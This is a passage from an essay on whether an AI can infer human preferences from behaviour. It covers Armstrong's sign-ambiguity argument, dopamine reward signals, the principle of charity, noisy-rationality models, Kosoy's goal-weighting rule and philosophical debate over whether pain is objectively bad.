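Armstrong's answer to the chess program was that an observer has to solve the *symbol grounding problem* for the person, which means finding out what the symbols inside the person stand for. His post *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* proposes that a variable inside an agent is a symbol for a quantity outside it, in a given set of environments, if an observer who knows the variable can predict the quantity well. One way to measure this is *mutual information*, the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another.

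A thermostat's internal variable passes this test for temperature in a laboratory. If someone leaves the thermometer in the sun or replaces the wire, the variable stops tracking the room's temperature but still tracks the current in the wire. Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is really measuring current. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) describes the whole problem as a practical one that algorithms have to solve by experiment, at least to some extent.

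The test cannot detect a reversed sign. Suppose a variable X in a person's brain is +1 in the warm room and −1 in the room where they get a shock, and the person visits both rooms equally often. Knowing X gives one bit of information about which room the person is in, and so does knowing −X, because X can be recovered from it. The test could therefore show that a group of neurons represents warmth, but not whether it represents warmth as good or bad.

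### If no part is a preference

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless the observer also had a function that mapped the brain model to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

He then questioned the labelled diagram itself, because perhaps none of the robot's parts corresponds to preferences. The robot might contain the quantities a, b, c and d, while its preferences are some function f(a, b, c, d) that only onlookers calculate and its programmer has no use for. Byrnes noticed the opposite possibility too, that someone could write a version of the program that calculates "preferences" and immediately deletes the result, without changing the robot's behaviour. So finding a quantity that matches a person's preferences would not show that it affects what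 they do.

Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot. He added that they might turn out to be a natural one once people had put some effort into defining them.

*Real Patterns* describes how this could happen. Dennett contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. Dennett argued that the order people see in one another's actions could come from many small processes, none of which contains a statement of the rule they jointly follow. Similarly, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. If wants are like that, a brain scan will find no table with the warm room at one end and the shock at the other. Onlookers could still calculate f, but they could calculate −f just as easily.

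### Alice and the poker game

Armstrong was nevertheless hopeful about looking inside. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. Either she wants money and expects to win, or she wants Bob and expects to lose. Her friends could probably tell which from how she responds when he flirts with her, or from what she does after glimpsing his cards. But the theorem allows for an agent that wants Bob and still acts, in every possible situation, exactly like one that wants money.

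Behaviour cannot distinguish those two agents, but their internal workings might. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* points out that two programs with identical outputs can use different internal models. An observer who examined those models might see that a player was "trying and failing to model Bob's thinking", as *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* puts it, rather than losing on purpose. That would show which of the player's actions were mistakes, something the policy alone cannot show.

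Armstrong then tried to extend this to people, who often build a mental model of a situation and label some outcomes in it as better or worse than others. He called such a model, together with its labels, a *proto-preference*. He acknowledged making the normative assumption that these labels, once sensibly combined, correspond to what the person wants.

A commenter on the same post asked how an observer would know which labels belonged to the person. Someone choosing a holiday for a friend who hates heat uses a mental model in which warm places are labelled bad. An observer who missed that the label belongs to the imagined friend would mistake the friend's preference for the person's own. The commenter also expected most neuroscientists to say that they could not find such models within ten years. Armstrong conceded that he had been "a bit glib" about neuroscience. The commenter still considered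 this the most promising approach to value learning.

Armstrong later built a research agenda around it. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes how the machine would do most of the inferring while people supply the assumptions and definitions. One of those definitions has to specify which kind of brain activity means "better" and which means "worse".

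### Reward signals in the brain

The best-studied candidate for such a label is the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. The neurons fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue predicted juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate.

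This pattern resembles the *prediction error* in temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state).

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward the learner expects from a state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much dopamine activity the formula explains, and some dopamine neurons respond to threats or to anything new. But suppose a scanner detected a signal in a person's brain that matched the formula perfectly.

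On the morning when the sign is smudged, the person expects the warm room but gets a shock, and the neurons suddenly stop firing. If each visit counts as a single step, the prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. The five readings of the person give different errors.

| Reading | Reward expected | Reward received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | +1 | −1 | −2 |
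| Negated | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The change in firing counts against the three degenerate readings, because under each of them the person got exactly the reward they expected. An observer who knew only the policy could not have ruled these readings out. Armstrong had suggested something similar in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, where he compared regret to temporal-difference learning because both reveal a mismatch between what someone expected and what happened. The argument assumes that the signal is a prediction error, and an observer who insisted on the greedy reading could still say that the neurons were doing something else.

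The signal does not distinguish the intended reading from the negated one, because replacing r and V with −r and −V always turns δ into −δ. When the neurons go quiet, one observer can say that things turned out worse than expected, and another that they turned out better. The physical activity is the same under both readings, as it is on Veedrac's two computers.

Firing rates do not show whether a signal means "better" or "worse" either, because more firing can mean either one, depending on the neuron. Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka reported in 2007 that neurons in the lateral habenula, a small region deep in the brain, respond in roughly the opposite way to dopamine neurons. In monkeys, they fired more at a cue that predicted no reward and less at a cue that predicted one. An observer who assumed that more firing always meant "better" would infer opposite goals from two parts of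 the same brain.

Finding a pair of reversals in the wiring would not identify a shock-seeker, because one of the brain's main circuits for starting a movement already contains such a pair. Cells in a region called the striatum inhibit other cells that normally hold movement back, so activity in the striatum releases the movement. Ordinary brains are full of these double reversals, so the backwards brain is hard to recognise even if it exists.

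Experiments that change the signal are more informative than recordings of it. When researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons in mice and rats, the animals returned to the places and repeated the actions that came with the stimulation. A burst of dopamine therefore tends to strengthen whatever the animal has just done. This effect doesn't depend on what anyone calls the signal, and it gives the observer a physical direction, much as the flow of heat does for temperature.

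To infer a goal from that direction, the observer again has to assume that a creature wants whatever its brain steers it towards. Neuroscientists rarely state this assumption because they have already made it in choosing their materials. They call juice a reward because thirsty monkeys will work for it, and they call certain neurons reward neurons because of how those neurons respond to juice. A scientist who believed that monkeys hate juice and always fail to avoid it could have made the same recordings and labelled them "punishment". Dopamine also seems to be a better measure of how hard an animal pursues something than of how much the animal enjoys it, so it would not settle how either room feels.

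### Keeping the scores with the part that uses them

The negated reading is dangerous because an assistant might take a table of scores from a person's brain and ignore the part of the brain that uses it. The ordinary chess computer scores a win as +1, and the reversed one scores it as −1. Someone who also knows whether the program looks for the highest or lowest score would not be misled by either number.

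An assistant could use the same information about a person. Let d be +1 if the person's planner usually takes the higher-scoring door, and −1 if it usually takes the lower-scoring one. The assistant then maximises d × R instead of R. On the intended reading, d is +1 and the assistant aims for warmth. On the negated reading, the scores are reversed but d is −1, so it still aims for warmth. The assistant can also correct the person's mistake with the smudged sign, since one mistake does not change which door the planner usually takes.

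This rule gives the same answer whichever way an observer writes down the signs. An assistant following it would still copy the person's mistakes if the observer had accepted the greedy reading, and evidence from inside the brain would help in that case. By relying on the word "usually", the assistant also assumes that people's ordinary choices get them what they want and that the exceptions are errors. Neither the wiring nor the prediction error establishes that.

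## Assuming that people are good at getting what they want

An observer who assumes that people usually get what they want can reject the shock-seeker after very few visits. According to de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, methods such as inverse reinforcement learning assume that a person acts effectively to get what they want. Philosophers defended a similar assumption in the 1970s, when they asked how anyone could come to understand a complete stranger.

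### Charity towards strangers

Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) each published a paper called *Radical Interpretation*. Davidson considered an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. Suppose one of these people says the same sentence whenever it rains. The speaker may see the rain and be saying that it is raining, or may be saying that the weather is dry and always be wrong about it. Both accounts fit everything the speaker says, just as (p, R) and (−p, −R) both fit everything a person does.

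Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that speakers are right about most things. He saw this as a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness or a guess about human nature. "Charity is forced on us", he wrote in 1974, because an interpreter who gives it up cannot credit anyone with any beliefs.

Lewis's version also covers desires. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked what else was needed to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. One of his principles, rationalisation, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what he ought to, which Lewis took to be roughly what we would believe and want in Karl's place.

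In the two-door example, the negated pair fails the first principle, since wanting shocks is no reason to walk through a door correctly marked "warm". But a person who wants shocks and believes that the signs are the wrong way round has a good reason to choose the warm room. This reading is consistent with rationalisation. The interpreter needs charity about beliefs to reject it, because anyone who had visited the room a few times would know what was in it.

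Rationalisation also allows the greedy reading, in which the person wants warmth when the sign is clean and a shock when it is smudged. Lewis discussed desires of this kind in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He thought an interpreter should presume that someone wants a long life, and not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. Both desires could explain the same behaviour. Lewis therefore accepted that assuming people are competent is not enough to determine what they want, and that the interpreter also needs a view about which desires are reasonable.

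The competence assumption may be a factual claim that people tend to get what they want, which could be false. It may instead be part of the definition of wanting something that a creature tends to pursue it successfully. Under this definition, a person who never moves towards a shock does not want shocks, and the negated pair describes nobody. I think Davidson and Lewis help most here, because the missing bit then comes from the meaning of "want", much as the direction of a temperature scale is a matter of definition. Armstrong could accept the definition and still point out that someone has to give it to the machine.

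The definition has to allow for some failure, since a smoker can want to quit for forty years and still smoke every day. The principle of charity is compatible with such cases as long as people generally succeed, but neither philosopher gave a rule for how many failures are too many or for which actions count as failures.

### What babies expect

People seem to expect competent action from an early age. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The babies then looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new to them. Babies usually look longer at things they did not expect. Another group had first watched the circle jump when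 the barrier was not in its way, and these babies showed no such difference. Gergely and Csibra concluded that babies expect an agent to take the most efficient route to its goal.

Shari Liu, Tomer Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether babies also use effort to work out what an agent prefers. A cartoon figure reached two targets equally often, but jumped higher barriers for one of them. When the figure then stood on flat ground with both targets in front of it, the babies looked longer if it went to the one it had worked less hard for. The result held when the researchers used steeper slopes or wider gaps instead of higher barriers.

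In this model, an agent acts when a target is worth more to it than the effort needed to reach it. If jumping a barrier takes 2 units of effort, and the figure jumps it for the blue target but not for the yellow one, blue is worth more than 2 and yellow is worth less. Reversing every number gives a figure that enjoys effort, dislikes both targets and always picks the worst option. This figure would also choose blue on flat ground. Looking times measure what babies predict, so strictly speaking they cannot show whether the babies think the figure wants the blue target. The researchers reached that conclusion by interpreting the babies charitably.

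Babies could not have learned by watching other people whether people pursue what they want or the opposite, for the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann's learner cannot. If people assume from infancy that others pursue what they want, the assumption must come from somewhere else. This fits Armstrong's claim that evolution gave people a shared way of interpreting each other, but it does not show that those interpretations are correct.

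### Noisy rationality at the two doors

Researchers usually write the competence assumption as the choice formula from the models of animal and human learning, with the reward R in place of the learned value Q. This model, known as *noisy rationality*, makes the probability of taking option a proportional to exp(βR(a)). *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) describes this assumption as ubiquitous in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains AI systems on people's choices between examples of behaviour.

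With two options, the formula depends only on the difference between their scores. The warm room scores +1 and the shock −1, so at β = 1 the person takes the warm room with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%. Under −R, the probability is 12%. Each visit to the warm room multiplies the odds of R against −R by e², about 7.4, and each visit to the shock divides them by the same amount. After nine warm visits and one shock, the odds are e^16, or nearly nine million to one. A learner using this model can see a few mistakes and still be almost certain that the person wants warmth.

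The model gets this result by requiring β to be positive. Suppose instead that β can be +1 or −1, and that the learner gives +1 a prior probability of q and considers R and −R equally likely at first. The warmth-seeker with β = +1 and the shock-seeker with β = −1 both choose the warm room 88% of the time, so the odds of the first explanation against the second stay at q/(1 − q) however many visits the learner sees.

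The odds between R and −R start even, because each goal can go with either sign of β, and approach q/(1 − q) as the visits rule out the two combinations that predict mostly shocks.

| Warm visits seen, with no shocks | Odds of R if β must be +1 | Odds of R if q = 0.9 | Odds of R if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 55 | 7.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 403 | 8.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 485 million | 9.0 | 1 |

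A learner that is 90% sure that people are competent can become at most 90% sure that this person wants warmth. If it is only 50% sure that people are competent, it learns nothing about whether the person wants warmth or wants to avoid it. Any confidence above 9 to 1 in the second column comes from ruling out a negative β.

Researchers could try to measure q by giving people a goal and watching whether they pursue it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came close to this when they taught participants a scoring system and then asked them to compare routes. When they fitted the model to the answers, they multiplied the scores only by positive numbers, which was reasonable because they had told the participants which scores were good. But the choices are evidence of competence only if the participants adopted the goal. Someone who suspected that the participants wanted low scores and failed to get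 them would draw the opposite conclusion from the same answers.

### Goals that are simple and well achieved

Noisy rationality commits the learner to one particular pattern of mistakes. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more general way to build in competence. She would credit an agent with goals that are short to describe and that the agent achieves better than most policies would. *PreDCA*, an overview of her plan for an AI that identifies its user and pursues the user's goals, gives each possible reward function U a weight proportional to

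2^−K(U) / Pr(a random policy scores at least as high on U as the agent does).

The numerator is an ordinary simplicity prior on the goal. The denominator is small when few random policies could achieve the goal as well as the agent does, so a goal gains weight if the agent is unusually good at achieving it. The formula does not include the length of the planner.

The overview originally had the inequality the wrong way round, so the formula would have picked the shock-seeker. A reader noticed that it gave a capable agent a low weight for its own goal. The writer checked with Kosoy and corrected the formula, explaining that she uses losses, which an agent minimises, while the overview used utilities, which an agent maximises.

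To see how the corrected version works, suppose a person chooses between the two doors a hundred times. The sign is clean ninety times, when the person takes the warm room, and smudged ten times, when the person gets the shock. A random policy tosses a coin each time. The description lengths in the table are invented, and the last column is the base-2 logarithm of the weight.

| Candidate goal | Bits to describe | Share of random policies that do at least as well | Net bits |
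|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 20 | 2^−56 | +36 |
| Shocks | 20 | Almost all | −20 |
| Nothing | 5 | All | −5 |
| Exactly what the person does | 40 | 2^−100 | +60 |

Kosoy's rule ranks warmth 56 bits above shocks, although the two goals are equally long, so it settles the sign. It also ranks warmth far above wanting nothing. This is consistent with Proposition 8, because the rule assumes that agents tend to be good at what they are trying to do, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's learner lacks. The goals would get the same weights if the creature sought shocks but always failed to get them, and the rule would then be wrong.

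The last row is a problem because the reward for following exactly this policy comes first, so the learner infers that the person wanted all ten shocks. A commenter under the overview raised the same objection. The commenter argued that if random policies choose every action with equal probability, the rule will imply that a person wants to act exactly as their own brain makes them act, once they have made more choices than the number of bits needed to describe their brain. The commenter is right, because each further choice makes a random policy less likely to match the person's choices by chance and adds nothing to the description of the brain.

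Another commenter replied that drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior solves the problem. The chance of drawing a given policy π is then roughly 2^−K(π), and the goal of following π takes roughly K(π) bits to describe. The two cancel, so this goal's net score is close to zero however long the learner watches.

In the two-door example, though, the repair also removes warmth's advantage. "Always take the warm room" is a very short program that gets more warmth than the person does, so a random policy drawn from the simplicity prior will match the person's warmth fairly often. Warmth and the exact policy both end up near zero, and only shocks stay clearly negative. The rule works best when a goal is easy to state but hard to achieve. For example, the aim of chess can be stated in a few lines, but any program that beats strong players is long, slow or both. For this reason, one of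 Kosoy's own definitions of goal-directed intelligence counts a program's computing time as well as its length. Much of what people care about is probably more like chess than like the two doors. Raising a child, for example, is something no short, fast program can do.

Even so, the rule may pick the wrong goal among those people achieve. One commenter compared happiness measured by certain brain chemicals with the kind of happiness people would value if they were much wiser, which would exclude keeping everyone's brain in a vat. An ordinary person's behaviour serves both about equally well, and the chemical version is probably shorter to describe, so the rule selects it. Kosoy has also accepted that some conjectures about how precisely behaviour fixes a goal need repair. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 account of her research programme, asked whether someone could alter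 a goal in a place the best policy never reaches. She agreed that this refuted a conjecture as stated, since the score could drop to zero after an action that the agent never takes but an assistant might well take.

Other researchers have built competence into formal definitions of goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats an agent as if it were trying to maximise the probability of some goal event. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning to measure how goal-directed a system is, either for a known utility function or across a set of candidates. Whether such a measure can distinguish a goal from its opposite depends on how it treats failure. If it allows a negative β, which means that a person tends to choose the options they value less, then wanting warmth and wanting shocks explain the person's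 choices equally well.

### When a regular mistake looks like a wish

In the table above, the person takes the wrong door at every smudged sign. The exact policy is only 20 bits longer than warmth, because "unless the sign is smudged" covers all ten mistakes, and it beats warmth by 24 bits, or about 17 million to one. If the ten mistakes had fallen at unrelated moments, listing them in the policy would have taken about 44 bits, and the exact policy and warmth would have been level at 36. Assuming competence works much better when mistakes are random than when they are regular, and many of the biases that psychologists study are regular.

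The noisy-rationality model has the same weakness. Each shock at a smudged sign is e² times more likely if the person wants a shock on those occasions, so it provides about 2.9 bits of evidence that they do. If a simplicity prior penalises the exception by 20 bits, shocks at seven smudged signs outweigh the penalty. From then on, a learner that allows the exception infers that the person probably wants those shocks, and it becomes more confident each time the person repeats the mistake.

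A person's mistake can even lead a learner to infer the opposite of their goal. One of Armstrong's readers suggested looking for biases in trades that make no sense together. Suppose a person trading tokens swaps an A and an E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A. They have an A again, but one E fewer. Later they swap an A for ten Es. The reader took this to show that the person values Es but tends to neglect small amounts, as many people neglect small fees. But all four trades also make sense if the person dislikes having the tokens. If an A is worth −20, an E −1, a B just above −21 and a C just below −20, every trade leaves the person better off. A learner that looks for the interpretation with the fewest mistakes will therefore conclude that the person wants to get rid of their tokens.

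The same problem could arise on a much larger scale. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's 2017 post asked what would happen if human actions, through effects that nobody yet understands, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A learner that assumes people are good at getting what they want might infer that they want that future. A learner that models what people believe as well as how they plan can avoid this inference, because people who cannot foresee an outcome are not choosing it.

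Another commenter defended the competence assumption as a first step, arguing that, combined with a preference for simple goals, it would at least move the learner from meaningless answers to wrong answers that were related to what people want. The commenter admitted that an AI built this way might produce drugged brains in vats. Armstrong doubted that even this first step would work, and thought that anyone who could specify human mistakes accurately enough to do better would already have done the hard part.

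### Learning the mistakes from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn an agent's systematic mistakes instead of assuming what they were. They simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to imitate how each agent planned. Because Armstrong and Mindermann had ruled out doing this from behaviour alone, Shah and colleagues tried two versions that added something more. In one, they told the learner the agent's reward for some of the tasks. In the other, they first trained the network to plan almost perfectly, so that learning started from the assumption that the agent was competent.

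In the experiment, learning an agent's planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues recommended combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases. The experiment also shows that a learner can start by assuming competence and later correct that assumption, though the agents were simulated and the corrections were small.

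Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an adversary could design a tiny bias that makes the inferred reward wrong by any amount. They also found conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, and supported this with simulated and human data. If real people meet those conditions, more accurate models of people should usually lead to better inferences. This reassurance does not cover a learner that has the sign of β wrong, because its model is far off, predicting 12% where the truth is 88%.

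Skalse and Abate studied which errors in the assumed model of behaviour are harmless. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can safely be wrong about the size of β, because this only rescales the inferred rewards without changing their order. But if it is wrong about how steeply a person discounts the future, it may infer a reward function that ranks policies incorrectly. Skalse and Abate also found that even mild errors in the assumed model can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

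### Competent people, wrongly modelled

More recent work shows that a learner can badly misjudge what someone wants even when that person makes no mistakes. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will cook more of them when it should look for healthier ice cream.

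They then built an example with three states. A dental appointment illustrates it well, though they did not use one. In ordinary life, the person scores 0 per step and waits for an appointment, which comes up with probability ε at each step. The dentist's chair scores −1. The relief afterwards scores a large number M and lasts one step before ordinary life resumes. The person could also stay in the chair for ever, which is the worst option.

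In one of Marklund and colleagues' diagrams, ε = 1/15 and M = 20, so a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. A person who plans ahead will choose the chair whenever they can, since it leads to relief. A common type of learner assumes that people compare only the rewards in the steps they are shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also count what they expect to happen afterwards, and the learner sees enough comparisons between single steps, the reward it infers for each state will equal that state's long-term value, up to a constant.

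| State | Real score | Score the learner infers, with ordinary life set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 0 | 0 |
| Dentist's chair | −1 | +16.8 |
| Relief | +20 | +18.9 |

The learner scores staying in the chair at 16.8 per step and the full cycle at only about 2.1. An assistant that maximises these scores keeps the person in the chair permanently, at −1 per step. For this value of ε, it does so whenever relief is worth more than about 1.08. Marklund and colleagues also show that a much slighter confusion of means with ends has the same effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

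The learner correctly assumes that the person in this example is perfectly competent, but it is wrong about what the person's choices are about. The assumption that people are good at getting what they want therefore has to be spelled out as a detailed account of how people choose before a machine can use it safely. The example is deliberately extreme, since the assistant can prolong the time in the chair but not the relief. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in more realistic settings with these features, but they have proved it only for this example.

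### Changing people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by getting people to choose as the model assumes, without changing what they want, rather than by looking for a better model of how people choose.

Participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid. In one version of the task, the vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A learner might assume that people prefer the clip with the higher points total, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call *partial return*, or the clip with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible driving. These assumptions can predict different choices, because a clip of a long detour for a coin may contain more points than a clip of the vehicle partway along the best route.

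The researchers tried three interventions and compared each with a control group:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. People's choices moved towards whichever quantity they saw, in groups of about 40. This works only if the researchers already know the reward function, so it serves as a proof of concept.
- They taught people to calculate one of the quantities, with ten participants in each group. Choices again moved towards the model that people had learned. When the participants had to apply the training to a new game, the effect survived for partial return but not for regret.
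- They changed only the wording of the question. This helped for some models in some settings.

Conformity did not always produce better inferences. Training in regret helped the learner recover a reward function that led to nearly optimal driving, but training in partial return gave comparatively poor results. The researchers suspect that training in regret failed to transfer because the calculations tired people out. The control group in that experiment was also already closer to the regret model than the trained participants were to partial return, which left less room for improvement.

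This approach could make feedback to an AI more reliable, because engineers control the questions they ask. It helps much less with ordinary life, where nobody has taught people a formula for choosing. It also assumes that the intervention changes how people express their goals but not the goals themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could rely on this because they had assigned the goals. If people were answering from their own values and their answers changed after training, an observer would have to decide whether they had become better at expressing what they wanted or had started to want something else.

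### Values that explain other values

De Font-Reaulx thinks that researchers have made the problem harder by treating a person's values as a long list of unrelated scores. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. He thinks people's values support one another in the same way that values support actions, so a machine could infer some values from others.

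His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic worth plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose Miriam scores the flu at −10 and the discomfort of the injection at −1, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 40% to 10%. The lower risk is worth 3 to her, so being vaccinated is worth 2. A learner given only the total might infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself. A learner that also represents the link between vaccination and flu risk can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and can predict that she would prefer a painless vaccine or a cure. The learner in Marklund and colleagues' example failed to make this distinction between means and ends.

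The connections also make it harder to reverse one value on its own. If Miriam liked having the flu, at +10, and still disliked injections, the vaccination would be worth −4 and a competent Miriam would refuse it. But the formula still holds if all the values are reversed at once, making the flu +10, the injection +1 and the vaccination −2. Only the assumption that Miriam gets vaccinated because she wants to be rules this out. De Font-Reaulx's proposal, which he has not tested in an experiment, would therefore reduce many separate questions about whether a value is positive or negative to one question for the whole network.

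Assuming that people are good at getting what they want also leaves open what to do when a value rests on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless, and asks whether an AI should help them smoke. Assuming that this person acts competently on their current beliefs gives the wrong answer about what they would want if they knew smoking was harmful.

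If an observer knew the sign of one value from some other source, that would fix the sign of everything connected to it. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which David Hume looks for such a value by asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy and, when asked why, says that sickness is painful. Hume thought that nobody could give a further reason for hating pain. De Font-Reaulx doubts that pleasure and pain are the basic scores from which people calculate everything else. But an observer who could recognise pain as bad without first assuming that people are good at avoiding it would have the missing bit of information.

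## The claim that good and bad mental states are objectively knowable

Pain is the obvious candidate for a value whose sign an observer could learn without first assuming that people are competent. Veedrac thought that a machine could acquire the knowledge people have of good and bad mental states, but never set out the argument step by step. The comments under Armstrong's posts contain all its parts:

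1. Some mental states are good in themselves and others are bad in themselves, whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A mind that understands experience can learn which are which.
3. People by and large seek the good states and avoid the bad ones.
4. Therefore, a learner with this knowledge can tell a person who pursues the good from a person who pursues the bad.

In the example of the two doors, the learner would know that the warm room feels good and the shock feels bad. If people seek what feels good, the person who takes the warm room wants it. The learner would also have a reason to think the person chose the shock by mistake when the sign was smudged. This counts against the greedy reading, in which the person wanted that shock.

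"Seek" has to mean that people aim for good states, not just that they end up in them, because someone who seeks shocks but always fails also ends up in the warm room. Whether people do aim for good states depends on the separate question of how what they pursue came to match what feels good.

### Is pain bad, or do people only avoid it?

Veedrac was tempted to say that people avoid misery because it is bad, rather than the other way round. If misery is bad only because people avoid it, a learner can't find out what is bad without first finding out what people are trying to avoid, which their behaviour doesn't reveal. If people avoid misery because it is bad, its badness is a separate fact that a learner might discover in some other way.

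In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008), Sharon Hewitt, who later published as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, defends this second view. She argues that goodness and badness are felt qualities of experience, like the redness in the experience of seeing a tomato. In her account, pleasure, happiness and peacefulness share one positive quality, and people get their idea of goodness from feeling it. Pain, fear and despair share the opposite quality, and she holds that an experience with that quality is bad whether or not anyone judges it to be.

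One objection is that pain's badness seems to depend on how the patient reacts to it. Patients on morphine, and some who have had a lobotomy, say that they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them. If the same sensation can be either awful or neutral, its badness seems to come from the reaction. The philosopher Sharon Street posed a dilemma for realists, who think that pain is bad independently of people's attitudes. If a negative reaction is not part of what makes a sensation a pain, somebody could enjoy a pain, and the realist would still have to call it bad. If the reaction is part of pain, then pain's badness depends on an attitude. Christine Korsgaard similarly argued that lying down or taking a tranquilliser makes pain less horrible by reducing the urge to fight it, although the sensations stay the same.

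Hewitt answers that the reaction is itself partly a feeling. Pain normally combines a sensation, such as burning or throbbing, with unpleasantness, and morphine removes the unpleasantness. She agrees with Street that the burning is not bad on its own, but argues that the unpleasantness is bad because of how it feels, regardless of any further reaction to it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, also defends the view that pain is bad because of how it feels. He argues that one can hold this view and still accept both that people might not have disliked pain and that pain nobody dislikes is not bad in itself.

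An anti-realist can still say that unpleasantness is only an urge to get away. This would undermine Veedrac's argument, because the learner would again have to infer what is bad from what people try to avoid. Hewitt replies with cases in which people's behaviour does not match what they feel. After an injury cuts someone's spinal cord, their leg can still pull away from a harmful stimulus in what looks like a deliberate escape, though they feel nothing. In another case, a patient with electrodes in her brain smiled and laughed when the researcher C. W. Sem-Jacobsen stimulated a supposed pleasure region, until one day she grew angry and said she did not enjoy it at all.

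Neither case is decisive. The spinal injury shows that a reflex can occur without a feeling, which Street can accept. The electrode case depends on trusting the woman's words over her smiles, and she may have enjoyed the stimulation until she tired of it. Hewitt's example of newborn babies is more persuasive. Newborns cannot plan an escape, and at first they cry only by reflex, but most people believe they can feel pain. Hewitt accepts that this example is not conclusive either.

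### Feeling good and being good

Even if unpleasantness is a real quality of experience, it may not be morally bad, and so may not give people a reason to prevent it. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, argues that people can find out whether it is bad by introspection. Just as someone can tell that the experience of seeing a lemon is bright by attending to it, they can tell that a pleasant experience is good. He thinks that both are facts about the experience and that anyone who denied them would be wrong.

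Sinhababu draws a much bigger conclusion than Veedrac. He argues that people disagree so widely about morality that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. In the *Odyssey*, for example, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu concludes that people should give up every moral belief except that pleasure is good and what follows from that, because looking inward is the only reliable way he knows of to form moral beliefs.

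He also responds to Street's argument that evolution had no reason to give people true moral beliefs. Creatures that could not tell what they were experiencing would have formed bad beliefs about their surroundings and died, so evolution made introspection fairly accurate. The belief that pleasure is good came as a by-product.

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that arguments of this kind use "good" in two senses. He imagines a nihilist who agrees that pleasure feels good and that nobody could be wrong about how it feels. This only describes an experience, and the nihilist sees no reason to add that pleasure is worth promoting. If value is something over and above the natural world, introspection reveals only the feeling. Eating bricks could be what has value instead, and people's experiences and beliefs would be the same. If value is part of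 the natural world, introspection does not reveal which part the word "good" refers to. Carlsmith thinks that Hewitt reaches her conclusion by defining goodness as the way pleasure feels, so the conclusion rests on that definition and direct acquaintance with pleasure adds little support.

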